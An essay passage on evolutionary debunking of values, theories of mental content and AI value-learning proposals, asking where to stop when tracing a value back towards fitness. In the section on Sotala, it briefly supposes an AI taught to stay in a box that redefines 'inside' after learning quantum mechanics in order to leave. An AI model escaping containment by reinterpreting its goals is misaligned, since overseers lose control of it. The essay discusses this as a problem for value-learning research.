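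The obvious objection is that Enoch defends beliefs about value by assuming that survival is good, which selection would have led people to believe whether or not it was true. His defenders can reply that scientists who explain why eyesight is reliable also rely on their eyes. That is a reasonable answer to a demand for proof without assumptions. But intelligent lions could likewise assume that killing a rival's cubs is good and conclude that selection had luckily led them to see it. A third-factor account shows how people could be right about value if its assumption is true, but it gives little help to someone who doubts the assumption.

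Enoch's account doesn't bring back the regress to fitness either. It requires survival to be good, but other things, such as friendship or a child's happiness, could also be good for their own sake. Survival also differs from inclusive fitness, since a sperm donor who dies young can still have hundreds of children.

In *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, Vavova (2014) questions what the debunker is entitled to assume. She contrasts an optometrist whose tests suggest that a patient is colour-blind with a sceptic who says that anyone's senses might be deceiving them but has done no tests. Most people ignore the sceptic and listen to the optometrist. For the facts of evolution to matter, the debunker has to offer evidence of actual error, as the optometrist does. Pointing out that people could have held countless other moral beliefs isn't enough, because that would be true whatever the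 origin of those beliefs, and a similar point would apply to beliefs about everything else.

So the debunker needs the premise Vavova calls *Gap*, that the beliefs that raise fitness differ from the beliefs that are true. An optometrist can find such a gap because she knows which of her test cards are green. The debunker likewise has to know something about which moral beliefs are true. Vavova presents this as a dilemma. If people may use their moral beliefs to check for errors, they will find that selection led them to the right view about many things, such as the importance of looking after children, and to the wrong view about others. If they may not use any moral beliefs, nobody can tell whether there is a gap, and the debunker is left with the sceptic's argument.

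Vavova seems right that biology alone can't establish a gap. But she doesn't accept every defence of realism. Ronald Dworkin suggested that people might count themselves lucky that their moral judgments match the truth. She compares this to a colour-blind patient who says he luckily got this colour right. Thomas Nagel rejected the Darwinian explanation of moral motives because he was more confident of realism than of that explanation. Vavova replies that being sure it is wrong to kick puppies is different from being sure it would be wrong whatever anyone's attitudes were.

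Her dilemma does much less damage to local arguments, because they explicitly rely on some values to test others. They are therefore suitable for tracing, provided that anyone using them states which values the test relies on.

### What a successful argument would do to a chain of purposes

Suppose a debunking argument succeeds against one link of the bloodline chain, such as the belief that attachment to one's relatives is worth having. Someone who holds that belief now has less reason to, but it doesn't follow that they should move down the chain and value surviving offspring or copies of genes instead. Kahane stresses that debunking is purely negative, so undermining one belief does not justify another.

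Debunking every other link in the chain would not show that fitness is good. Fitness comes last because the "what for?" questions run out there, not because anyone has shown that it is good. The belief that it is good would face the same test as the others. If someone believes it because having many descendants seems obviously worthwhile, selection can explain why it seems so. If they believe it because biology places fitness at the end of the chain, the belief has no support, since biology describes what selection favoured and not what is worth pursuing.

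A critic also can't use the two arguments together. A debunking argument assumes that selection is no guide to value, so a critic who uses one to dismiss a father's love can't then tell him to pursue the evolutionary fitness that his love was selected for.

The force of a debunking argument also depends on whether the person has a belief it could undermine. Kahane observes that the epistemic premise assumes *objectivism*, his term for the view that values are independent of people's attitudes. If there is no independent truth about value, it makes no sense to object that selection failed to track it. A debunker can attack a father's claim that his daughter's life would matter even if nobody cared about it, but has no such claim to attack if the father says only that he loves her and wants her to live. An anti-utilitarian who rejects objectivism, as Bernard Williams did, has no reason to worry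 about Greene's and Singer's arguments.

Street holds that truths about value depend on people's attitudes, but she still thinks a person's value judgment can be wrong, for instance if it would not survive scrutiny in light of their other values. On such a view, the origin of a value doesn't discredit it, but learning the origin may prompt someone to notice that the value conflicts with others they hold. Her view could also supply a rule for where to stop tracing a value back.

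Someone unsure whether values are independent of attitudes can reasonably give a debunking argument some weight without treating it as decisive. They can ask how strong the evidence is that selection explains the particular belief, whether the belief responds to anything that could make it true, and whether it has other support.

### Partiality to one's group and care for one's children

Selection probably influenced both partiality to one's group and care for one's children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that belief in special duties to relatives may come partly from an evolved tendency to favour kin, and Street offers a similar explanation of bias against outsiders. An evolutionary explanation alone therefore can't be a reason to keep one and discard the other.

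To test group partiality and parental care, we first have to state the beliefs behind them. The belief behind group partiality might be that we have a reason to treat people worse simply because they are outsiders. The belief behind parental care might be that a child's needs give its parents a strong reason to meet them.

There is better evidence that selection explains parental care than that it explains the other value, as the dependence of young mammals on their parents suggests. On Joyce's and Kahane's schema, this would make parental care the more vulnerable of the two. But the two values differ in how they respond to the facts, and Joyce's story about John and Sally depends on this difference.

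In 1971 Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that they were being grouped by their taste in abstract paintings, but assigned them at random. Each boy then allocated small sums of money to others, whom he knew only by number and group. The boys tended to favour their own group, and often gave it less money if doing so put it further ahead of the other group. The groups had no history, shared projects or quarrel. A preference that appears under such conditions doesn't depend on anything outsiders have done or deserve, just as John's suspicion doesn't depend on anything Sally has done.

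In a 1993 experiment, however, David Karp and colleagues found no favouritism when participants knew that their own payment didn't depend on what others gave them. The bias may therefore reflect an expectation that members of a group will look after one another. If so, it responds to something real, and people sometimes have good reason to rely on those likely to help them. But this reason for trusting group members more doesn't support the belief that outsiders matter less, and it disappears when an outsider proves equally trustworthy.

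Parental care depends on what the child needs. Parents do more for a baby or a sick adult son than for a healthy adult son. Adoptive parents respond to the same needs without being genetically related to the child. When families discover that a hospital switched their babies years earlier, the parents are often desperate to keep the child they have raised, even if they also want to know the other one. If parents' sense of obligation depended only on genes, it would move to the other child as soon as they saw the test results.

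Some of what parents believe fails this test. Kahane mentions a doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable, and would think so if he did the opposite. Her opinion of his character doesn't respond to the facts, though her belief that he needs her help may. A parent who thought an adopted child deserved less than a biological child with the same needs and the same history in the family would be in the same position as someone who thinks outsiders matter less.

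Responding to a child's needs doesn't prove that those needs matter independently of anyone's attitudes, since a debunker can say that selection built the response because it was useful. But the belief that parents should meet their children's needs has support besides parental feeling. Children can't look after themselves, they suffer when nobody does, and the people who live with them are usually best placed to help. According to Crisp, de Lazari-Radek and Singer allow that greater obligations to one's own children might be justified in some such way, as long as strong feeling isn't the only argument for them. This case for parental care depends on the belief that suffering is bad. If a global debunking argument defeats that belief, it also defeats the case for parental care and the main objection to mistreating outsiders.

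More evidence could change the comparison. If people consistently stopped favouring their own group when outsiders were equally trustworthy and in need, group partiality would look more like a rough way of choosing partners and less like a prejudice. If parents' sense of what they owed a child varied with genetic relatedness even when need and shared history were the same, parental obligation would look less like a response to the child. On the evidence so far, someone tracing these values has good reason to distrust the belief that outsiders matter less, but no comparable reason to distrust the belief that their children's needs matter.

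## Stopping at the nearest end that still exists

Under the most cautious stopping rule, people trace a lost value back to what it was for and stop at the first end that meets two conditions. Their new world model has to contain that end, and the end has to set the lost value apart from their other values.

A woman leaves out a bowl of milk every night to please the spirits of the house, and then she stops believing in spirits. Pleasing them is no longer possible, so she asks what it was for. It was supposed to keep the house from burning down. She still believes in houses and fires, so she can stop there and buy a smoke alarm, without asking why she wants to protect the house.

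The second condition matters when a chain passes through something people use for almost everything. Suppose a man spends his weekends digging for buried treasure that turns out to be a legend. He wanted the treasure for the money, which still exists, but he has dozens of reasons to want money. If he was digging to pay for his daughter's operation, the rule is to continue past money to the operation.

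Under this rule, tracing a value back will rarely end at fitness. That alone doesn't justify the rule, since an arbitrary rule could also avoid an unwelcome answer. Better support comes from philosophers who faced the same regress when trying to explain what an animal's mental states are about.

### What the frog's signal is about

When a small dark object, usually a fly, moves across a frog's field of view, a signal in the frog's brain makes it shoot out its tongue. According to *teleological theories of mental content*, what the signal represents depends on its biological function or that of the systems that use it. Function here usually means the effect for which natural selection favoured something. Such theories can explain how an animal makes mistakes, because a signal can represent flies even when a speck of dirt triggers it, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping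 blood.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1990 that function doesn't determine a single answer. The possible answers differ on when the frog has made a mistake.

| What the signal is about | Frog snaps at an inedible pellet | Frog snaps at an inedible fly | Frog snaps at an edible beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A fly | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
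| Food | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |
| Something that raises fitness | Mistake | Mistake | Correct only if the meal helps the frog to reproduce |

Fodor was mainly worried about the first two answers. Most of the small dark things in the frog's evolutionary past were flies, so he thought selection couldn't have favoured detecting flies rather than small dark things, or the reverse. Papineau, in *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish translation of a 1998 paper, replies that biologists want to know why a trait helped as well as when, and that they use only causally relevant descriptions. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* describes appealing to the target of selection as by far the most common answer to Fodor.

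That appeal can rule out features that merely accompanied the useful ones, but it doesn't settle whether the signal represents a fly, a meal or a brood of tadpoles, because each led to the next and all of them mattered to selection. Papineau points out in *Is Representation Rife?* that catching a fly does the frog no good unless the fly reaches its stomach, that a full stomach does no good unless nutrients reach the blood, and that none of this counts for selection without offspring. One could then ask why the signal doesn't simply represent a "reproduction enhancer". The bloodline chain raises the same question of where to stop.

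### Neander's antelope

Karen Neander isolated the difficulty in *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995) with the example of an imaginary mountain antelope, which Papineau describes. The antelope has a trait that alters its haemoglobin. The altered haemoglobin takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelope live on higher ground, where it finds plenty of food and so has more young. Selection favoured the trait because of all five effects, and Neander accepts them all as its functions.

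She then asks what would show that this trait, and not some other part of the animal, was malfunctioning. An antelope with properly altered haemoglobin may still take up too little oxygen because its lungs are diseased. The fault must lie in the trait only when the haemoglobin is unaltered, so altering the haemoglobin is the trait's specific function.

Each further effect depends on more of the animal. Taking up oxygen requires working lungs, living on a mountainside also requires sound legs, and raising young requires nearly everything the antelope has. The trait is for fitness, but every other adaptation is too, so that answer doesn't distinguish this one. The stopping rule's second condition applies the same reasoning to values.

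Neander concludes that the frog's signal represents a small dark thing, because detecting small dark things is the most immediate effect of the frog's detector. Papineau accepts her account of functions but rejects this use of it. He points out that the detector's effects are that the tongue goes out, the frog catches something and the frog gets fed, and that detecting something is not one of them. It is as natural to say that the tongue goes out in response to flies as in response to small dark things, so choosing the second description assumes the answer it was supposed to provide. He seems right, because Neander's test is for sorting effects, and what a signal represents is not one of its effects.

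### Millikan's answer

Ruth Millikan looks instead at how the animal uses the signal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, she treats a representation as a message from a producer to a consumer. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive. Diving wastes energy unless there is danger, so the divers benefit in the usual way only if the slap corresponds to danger. On her account, the slap therefore represents danger. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal and the mechanism that works the tongue consumes it. That mechanism's function is to feed the frog, which it can do only if there is food where the tongue lands. So Millikan holds that the signal represents frog food.

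Neander objected that this reasoning makes the content absurdly specific. An infected fly won't benefit the frog, and a healthy one may not either if a crow is nearby, so the signal would have to represent uninfected food with no crow around. Millikan replied that the frog's visual system can't have the function of producing such a specific signal, because nothing that reaches it carries information about infections and crows.

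Papineau raises a similar objection. A fly might contain a substance that sterilises the frog, so if content depends on whatever the frog needs to benefit, there is no reason to stop at food. Millikan could answer as before that nothing reaching the frog's eye reveals whether a fly will sterilise it. But a good enough imitation of a fly would also look just like food, so this answer seems to count against her own reading too. *How Frogs See the World* argues that her reading doesn't fit the best scientific explanations of what frogs do, which require a content that includes being small, dark and moving but not being food.

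Paul Pietroski's 1992 story of the kimu shows what is at stake for values. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation lets some of them detect red. They enjoy the sight so much that every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Pietroski thinks the kimu want to see something red, but on Millikan's theory the state that sends them uphill represents a place without snorf. If the sunrises turned grey and the flowers died, a kimu might ask what to seek instead. It should look for other red things if Pietroski is right, whereas Millikan's theory implies that it had only ever wanted safety.

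The kimu surely also have reason to avoid being eaten. That is a reason for them to add a wish for safety to their wish for red things, but it doesn't show that the two were always the same wish.

*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports an apparent consensus that none of the many proposed solutions to Fodor's problem is convincing. The dispute therefore doesn't settle exactly where to stop, but it gives some support for stopping early, because Neander, Millikan and Papineau all treat fitness as an answer a theory of content should avoid.

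### Why desires have objects short of fitness

Papineau thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to frogs. In his 1998 paper he suggests there may be no fact about exactly what the frog's signal represents, because frogs lack separate beliefs and desires. People have both, and he thinks their desires have definite objects.

To explain why, Papineau compares people with two imaginary kinds of creature. Simpletons respond to each stimulus with a fixed behaviour, as frogs supposedly do. Super-brains have beliefs, but use them only to choose whatever they think will maximise their reproductive success. A super-brain might want ice cream to help it reproduce, but would stop wanting it after learning that ice cream didn't help. Papineau admits that he keeps drinking beer even after discovering that it only hinders his reproductive success. He explains why selection didn't make us super-brains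 in much the same way as Cosmides and Tooby do.

He then has to identify which of a desire's many effects is its object. Hunger, for example, leads someone to move an arm and put a spoonful of food in their mouth. The food reaches their stomach, they digest it, and they stay healthy, survive and reproduce.

Papineau rules out effects from both ends of the sequence. The arm movement depends on what the person believes. If they thought the food was in a cupboard across the room, the same desire would make them walk there, so moving the arm can't be what this desire is specifically for. Digestion and everything after it depend on other organs. If the stomach fails to digest the meal, the desire has still done its job. That leaves getting food into the stomach, which is the function specific to the desire and therefore, on his theory, its object.

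The same test separates sex from reproduction. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau accepts that the desire for sex also has the functions of leading to conception and healthy offspring. But if a couple fails to conceive because one of them doesn't produce normal eggs or sperm, nothing is wrong with their desire. Only a lack of sexual activity would imply that the desire was malfunctioning.

If people were super-brains, all their values would be means to reproduction, and the argument for serving fitness would be sound. Papineau's theory explains how human desires can be for something other than reproduction even though selection produced them. But the theory is about desires in general, and a value as elaborate as family honour may have no single function specific to it.

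### Counting what a translation loses

We can also make the case against tracing too far in terms of information. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a person has held exactly one of eight equally likely values, and a friend has to guess which one from the end the person now serves. The values are a liking for sweet food, a liking for fatty food, a fear of snakes, a fear of heights, love for one's children, loyalty to brothers and sisters, sexual desire, and a wish for a lasting partner.

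A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If each value has its own nearest end, the end identifies the value, and the friend gains 3 bits, because three such questions can pick one value out of eight. One step further, pairs of values share an end. Sweet and fatty food both provide energy, both fears prevent injury, both kinds of family feeling help relatives survive, and sex and partnership both lead to children. The friend can tell which pair the value came from but not which member, and so has 2 bits. At fitness, all eight values share the same end, so the friend gains 0 bits.

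In symbols, with $V$ for the original value and $E$ for the end that the translation serves, the information retained is

$$I(V;E) = H(V) - H(V \mid E)$$

$H(V)$ is the friend's uncertainty before learning the end, here $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, and $H(V \mid E)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, which is 0 bits at the nearest ends, 1 at the four shared ends and 3 at fitness. How the values are divided among the ends also matters. If five of the eight values led to one end and the other three kept their own, there would still be four ends, but learning the end would remove only about 1.55 bits of uncertainty instead of 2.

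If each end leads to just one further end, information lost at one step can't be recovered at a later one. So when two values share their nearest surviving end, tracing them further won't separate them, and the person has to describe that end more narrowly or let the two values merge. The treasure hunter could recover information by looking past money to a further end only because money leads to many different ends and he knew which one he had in mind.

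But losing information is harmless if the values were only means. A woman who wanted a bus or a taxi just to reach the hospital loses nothing if a friend drives her there, and it no longer matters which of the two she was waiting for. To a super-brain, all eight values would be only means, so merging them at fitness would lose nothing it cared about. The information argument therefore assumes that people hold at least some of these values for their own sake. That doesn't follow from the arithmetic, but it is plausible, since people keep their desires when told that satisfying them won't help them reproduce.

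Keeping values distinct does not guarantee a good translation either. One could translate each of the eight values into an instruction to wear a different colour of hat. The friend would recover all 3 bits from the hat, but the translation would be useless. Counting bits can reveal that a translation has merged things someone cared about separately, but not whether the ends it kept apart are the right ones.

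### Trivial ends and arbitrary links

One objection to the rule is that the nearest surviving end may be trivial. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them toward magnetic north and so down into the mud, where there is little of the oxygen that would kill them. The philosopher Fred Dretske pointed out that a bar magnet held nearby can lead them upward to their deaths. If the magnets are for following a magnetic field, they have worked correctly even when the bacteria die.

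The woman with the bowl of milk could make a similar mistake. She found the bowl empty every morning and took this to mean that the spirits had come. But an empty bowl is an earlier link in the chain than a house safe from fire, and the neighbour's cat can also drink the milk.

The reply is that the woman wanted the bowl empty only as a sign that the spirits were pleased, so the empty bowl was never an end. Emptying it herself wouldn't have satisfied her. Papineau sets aside the arm movement for a similar reason, since the person moved the arm only because of a belief about where the food was. The woman may discover, though, that she also liked standing at the back door for a minute at dusk. That is a small but real end on a different branch of the chain, and she can keep doing it and still buy the smoke alarm.

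A harder objection is that people can divide the links as finely as they like. Someone could insert having the family surname, or looking like the grandparents, between the family's blood and belonging to the family. Whichever they insert first becomes the nearest end.

Neander's theory has the same problem. The lungs put oxygen into the blood by changing the pressure in their air sacs, so one could ask why changing the pressure isn't their specific function. Neander answers with a method from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who explains a complex system by dividing it into parts, then dividing those parts, and so on. She stops dividing at the level where the organ appears as a single part, and counts its immediate effect at that level as its specific function.

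This still requires someone to choose the system. In *Is Representation Rife?* Papineau concedes that the frog's signal may represent a fly to the system that catches prey and a source of nutrients to the larger system that digests it. He adds that if we treated people's beliefs about possible sexual partners as parts of a system for conceiving children, those beliefs would represent possible co-parents. To give beliefs and desires definite objects, he has to insist that a person's belief-desire psychology is the system that matters.

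Someone translating their own value has a good reason to insist on that too, because they have lost something they wanted. They can then split one link into two only if they would care about getting one part without the other. If they would be equally happy with a grandchild who had a different surname, the surname isn't a separate link. If they would mind, it is, because they care about the surname too. This makes the rule usable, but it means that the person's wants, not biology, determine where the links fall.

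### From what a desire is for to what deserves support

Even a correct theory of what a state represents may not establish what anyone should promote, because a function alone gives nobody a reason to act. The heart's function is to pump blood, for example, but that alone gives surgeons no reason to keep it beating during a bypass operation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of these theories accept that no "ought" follows from a function.

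A defender can reply that the rule's reasons don't come from the theory. The person already cares about something, and the theory only helps identify what that is. Its role is like that of a translator, who has to get a contract's terms right but doesn't decide whether the client should sign it.

The reply works, but the rule is limited because it translates bad values as faithfully as good ones. In 1449 the city of Toledo barred descendants of converted Jews from public office, and other Spanish institutions later demanded proof of "purity of blood". An official who discovered that blood carries no religious taint could ask what purity had been for. The nearest surviving end might be keeping certain families out of office. Those families still exist, and the wish to exclude them is quite distinctive, so under the rule he should go on excluding them for some other reason. He needs to criticize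 the value morally as well as translate it.

Theories like Papineau's also have trouble with the cases where people need the rule. On his account, a desire is for an effect that earlier desires of its kind produced. But no wish to continue the family's blood ever caused hereditary blood to pass down the generations, since there was no such substance. The theory might then imply that the wish was always for something it did bring about, such as children who belonged to the family. That would fit the rule well, but it is hard to believe of someone who grieves on learning about DNA.

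A common suggestion is that people build thoughts of things that don't exist from ideas of things that do, as they might build the idea of a unicorn from ideas of a horse and a horn. On that view, the wish really was for a substance running through the family, and the person who now turns to belonging has to decide that it is an acceptable replacement.

### Applying the rule to the bloodline

The person who mourned the family's blood valued something that the new world model doesn't contain. The next link in the chain is children who belong to the family. This link meets the first condition, because families still exist, and so do the practices that make a child part of one, such as raising it, naming it and acknowledging it as a relative.

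Belonging also distinguishes this wish from others. The next link, attachment and mutual support, could come equally well from a happy marriage, a few old friends or a monastery, so tracing the wish of someone who had lost any of those might lead to the same link. Hunger and fear of predators can also be traced back to surviving offspring. The rule therefore stops at belonging. By that standard the adoption is a good choice, and the rule gives the person no reason to envy the sperm donor whose forty children have never heard of the family.

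The person still has to decide what makes a child belong now that blood can't be the test. One Roman answer was adoption. In AD 4 Augustus adopted his stepson Tiberius, who was no blood relation, and made him his heir. But Augustus also had Tiberius adopt Germanicus, the grandson of Augustus's sister, so he still cared about blood.

Some people might give a different first answer, that the blood stood for descent, meaning that each child came from a parent in the line. Descent still exists in the new world model, even between people ten generations apart who share no DNA from that line. To find out which answer is theirs, they can imagine two children. One was adopted at birth and grew up in the family, and the other is a biological child whom the family never met. Someone who thinks that only the second child continues the line cares about descent, so for them the rule stops at descent.

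Even then it doesn't lead to fitness. One child in each generation is enough to continue a line of descent, whereas fitness increases with the number of copies of the ancestor's genes. A distant descendant also counts fully as a descendant even if none of the ancestor's DNA is left, though they would add nothing to the ancestor's fitness.

If the person wanted the bloodline itself to continue, for no further reason, then there is no further end to trace the value back to. The rule can't supply a replacement, and they may have lost something they cared about.

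## Stopping at rewards, needs or evolved motives

Someone who wanted the bloodline for its own sake had no further purpose in wanting it, but there is still an explanation of how they came to want it. Perhaps their parents praised them for taking an interest in the family, or the wish grew out of the attachment that mammals have to their young. Several writers on AI think a machine that learns human values should look for them among facts like these. Their answers all stop within human psychology, at least one step before the explanation reaches fitness.

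### Concepts as tools for getting reward

A person who uses the word "family" is sorting people into those who belong and those who don't. Sotala (2016) suggests in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that minds sort things largely because doing so helps them get rewards. A reward here is the brain's signal that something good or bad has happened, such as the pleasure of eating or the pain of a burn. Selection gave animals rewards for things that tended to go with fitness, much as the simulated creatures came to like opening boxes.

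Reinforcement learning distinguishes reward from *value*, which in this technical sense means the total future reward an agent can expect from a situation, with later rewards counting for less. If taking action $a$ in situation $s$ brings reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, then

$$V(s) = \max_a \, [\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,]$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Suppose that standing under a ripe fig tree is worth 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A spot one step from the tree has a value of 9, whichever side it is on, and a spot five steps away has a value of about 5.9. An animal does well to treat all the spots next to the tree as the same kind of place, because one step from any of them leads to figs.

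Sotala thinks concepts form in roughly this way. He cites a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. Its internal representations of Space Invaders put game situations close together if they had similar values, even when they looked different on the screen. He accepts that this is only slight evidence about people, who also form concepts out of curiosity. He defines human values as concepts that cover situations that have rewarded us before, and that we now value for their own sake.

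If a discovery then upsets one of these concepts, people can redraw it in whichever way they find most rewarding. Sotala's main example is land ownership after the invention of aircraft. American law had given landowners everything above their land "to an indefinite extent, upwards", until Congress made the airways public and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala guesses that Congress and the Court chose the new concept because landowners lost little by it and it made air travel possible.

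The facts of the 1946 case fit this guess quite well. Thomas Causby raised chickens beside an airfield in North Carolina, and military planes passed over his farm at 83 feet. About 150 of his chickens flew into the walls in fright and died. The Court held that the government owed him compensation for flights that low, and that he owned as much of the air as he could use along with the land, a new boundary that followed what owners had used the air for.

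But the case doesn't show that anyone worked out which boundary would bring the most reward, and there may have been no such boundary. Some landowners no doubt cared more about complete control of their land than about other people's journeys. Until somebody decides whose rewards count, the instruction to choose the most rewarding version of a concept doesn't determine which version to choose.

A person redrawing one of their own concepts can consult their own rewards. This is simpler, but it will correct a prejudice only if the prejudice starts to hurt that person. Sotala suggests that a parent who opposes gay rights may change their mind when their child comes out, because the rights now benefit someone they love. The parent has learned something, but the rights mattered just as much to other people's children before then.

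### The physicist at the window

Many discoveries don't change people's values. When children learn that a tall glass may hold no more juice than a short, wide one, few of their values depended on confusing height with volume, and they can drink the juice to find out which of the two they care about.

Quantum mechanics looks more threatening, because location isn't a well-defined or fundamental property in it. Yet a physicist who learns this doesn't conclude that it is safe to jump out of a sixth-floor window. Sotala attributes this to the physicist's rewards, which still depend on experiences such as hunger and pain, and on related things such as health and time with friends. Deciding that food has no definite location won't make anyone less hungry. The physicist uses quantum concepts for research, which pays the rent, and everyday concepts for decisions such as whether to jump out of a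 window.

He would like an AI to reason the same way. Suppose an AI believed in classical physics when its programmers taught it to stay in a box. When it learns quantum mechanics, it shouldn't leave because it decides that "inside" was never well defined. He therefore wants its rewards to remain defined over the old model, so that it chooses whichever new version of "inside" does best by the old standard. He admits he has no rigorous way to do this.

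The proposal resembles de Blanc's, which gives each new state the worth of the old states it corresponds to, and it has the same trouble when something in the old theory has no counterpart in the new one. The physicist's window and dinner survive the change of theory. But if the person who mourned the family's blood found it rewarding that a substance was passing down the line, the old standard refers to something that never happens in the new model, so every option scores zero on it. Their other rewards, which the change of theory did not threaten, can still guide them.

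### Whether reward is the right place to stop

One could also stop at reward itself. Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, discusses a proposal by Sezener that equates a person's values with their reward function, the rule that determines when the brain produces rewards. A machine would observe the person's behavior and search for a program that could generate the rewards behind it. Sotala himself wants a model to capture why people value something like land ownership, so that it can work out compromises when circumstances change.

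In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin notes that humans value things in many different ways and asks which of them an AI should learn. The choice matters in addiction, for example, because wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain, and an addict can crave a drug he hardly enjoys any more. Sotala gives more weight to liking, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also describes a test in which children point at either a tray of two treats or a tray of five, and receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A machine that learned only from their choices would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

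Even liking seems wrong as the final end. Suppose a hypnotist could make the person who mourned the family's blood forget about DNA and believe in hereditary blood again. All the old satisfaction would come back, so if the satisfaction was what they valued, hypnosis would be the best translation of that value. Most people would refuse it because they wanted the blood to continue, not just to believe that it did.

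Sotala anticipates this problem for the AI. He wants its rewards to depend on its model of the world closely enough that redefining its way out of the box would count as self-delusion. The requirement is sensible, but it changes where the tracing stops, because the AI would then care about being in the box, and the reward would only be how it learned to care.

### Rebuilding values from basic needs

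In a later online discussion, Sotala suggested that people in an ontological crisis can work out how to think in the new model by asking what would best fulfil their values. Another participant was puzzled, since a crisis seems to leave those values undefined. Sotala replied that most crises don't affect a person's real core values. He suspected that these are things like feeling loved instead of despised, safe instead of threatened, and competent instead of useless.

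His reason is that these feelings depend on patterns in experience, not on theories. An infant might start with an innate drive to make its caregivers smile, and gradually develop a more sophisticated sense of what being loved is like. An adult who learns about DNA can still recognise a smile. If the wish for a continuing bloodline was a strategy for feeling loved and secure, the person can look for another strategy.

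Sotala supports this with the example of an athlete who becomes disabled. The athlete may have felt that sport was fundamental to who they were, but may still build a different life and identity. Sotala suspects that people have a fixed set of basic desires, with increasingly elaborate plans built on top of them, and that a large enough change in belief can lead people to revise any of the plans.

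The athlete's recovery is weak evidence for this. A widower may marry again and be happy, but we wouldn't infer that he had loved his first wife as a means to feeling loved. People who recover from a loss have come to care about something new, which needn't serve the same end as what they lost.

He also says that people are pursuing a feeling and not a state of the world, which raises the difficulty about hypnosis again. A mother whose son is missing at sea wants him to be safe, and she would rather hear bad news from the coastguard than a comforting lie. The proposal is more plausible if the needs are for *being* loved and safe rather than for feeling loved and safe, but people can meet such general needs outside a family. Someone whose picture of the world has collapsed may find a list of needs a useful place to start again. But as a translation of the wish for a bloodline, the list keeps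 very little that was specific to that wish.

### The values people share with other mammals

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into three components: mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural development. They assume that a machine will learn most of what it needs by watching people, but must start with a rough idea of what people value. A better first guess would let it learn from fewer examples and make fewer dangerous mistakes. For instance, a domestic robot might know that the family cat is nutritious without knowing that the family loves it.

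They turn to affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotion, for the first guess. Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven identified seven emotional systems that mammals share, which they called seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief and play. These systems lie mostly in old regions of the brain beneath the cortex. Two of them bear directly on family feeling. Care produces tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones, and involves the hormone oxytocin. Panic/grief produces the distress of a young animal separated from its caregiver, and drives animals to seek one another's company.

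Sarma and Hay suggest that many cultures in conflict may hold different positions that rest on shared values. They take the distinction between positions and values from negotiation theory. For example, if one friend wants an Indian meal because he likes spicy food, and the other wants an Italian meal because she likes noodles, a Thai restaurant may please them both. In these terms, "our blood must continue" might be a position, and attachment to one's children might be the value behind it.

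The restaurant example works because both friends are happy with the Thai meal. If she had wanted Italian food because her grandmother used to cook it, she would have lost something even if the Thai meal had noodles. Neuroscientists can find the systems that make people care about their families, but to learn whether a substitute is good enough, somebody has to ask the person who would accept it.

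Sarma and Hay say that mammalian values are not the same as human values, so they probably wouldn't want anyone to use their list as a stopping rule. Used that way, it would discard many human values, including concern for distant descendants. A cow may call for days after a farmer takes away her calf, but nothing suggests that cows care about descendants they will never meet. Caring about great-great-grandchildren requires the human ability to think about them, and the idea that a family line ought not to die out comes from culture.

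They expect that some cultural values would reappear as the machine learned about people, while others might no longer serve a purpose, like the norms of a war zone for a family that has escaped to a peaceful country. That is reasonable for customs that solved a problem, but less convincing for a custom like naming a child after a grandparent, which people enjoy whether or not it solves anything.

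The science is also less settled than a list of seven systems implies. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, for example, disputes that each kind of emotion has its own dedicated circuit. Sarma and Hay acknowledge that there are competing theories. The disagreement probably doesn't matter much here, since hardly anyone doubts that mammals become attached to their young.

But attachment needs a way to identify its object. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb soon after giving birth, and she usually butts other lambs away. Shepherds sometimes persuade a ewe whose lamb has died to accept an orphan by dressing it in the dead lamb's skin. People who believed in hereditary blood also had a marker for identifying which children to care for. When they lose that marker, they can still care, but that capacity doesn't settle whether family membership should now depend on descent, upbringing or something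 else.

### Why Dearnaley stops at adaptations

A proposal by Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, comes closer to fitness. His *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* defines human values as the evolved adaptations that humans, as social animals, have about outcomes. His examples include a liking for flowers, seashores, mild temperatures, honesty and a certain amount of freedom. Some adaptations make people want things for themselves and their relatives, such as all the money in every bank in town. Others are compromises that let groups cooperate, such as accepting that most of the money belongs to somebody else.

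He means this as a definition for AIs that already want to learn human values, and as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He doesn't claim that evolutionary psychology can supply the details yet, and he concedes that much of it consists of plausible stories, which are easier to invent than to test. He also doesn't think that our adaptations determine a ranking of every possible outcome. They make it clear that killing everyone would be terrible, but they leave many other things open to argument and give almost no basis for preferring one geography of Jupiter's moons to another.

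Dearnaley mentions only in passing that he isn't proposing fitness as the target, but his definition explains why. He is defining the values that humans have, and fitness explains why they have those values but isn't one of them. People may like flowers because flowers showed their ancestors where to find food, but he tells a commenter that people liking flowers is reason enough for a city to have them.

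#### The taste for sugar

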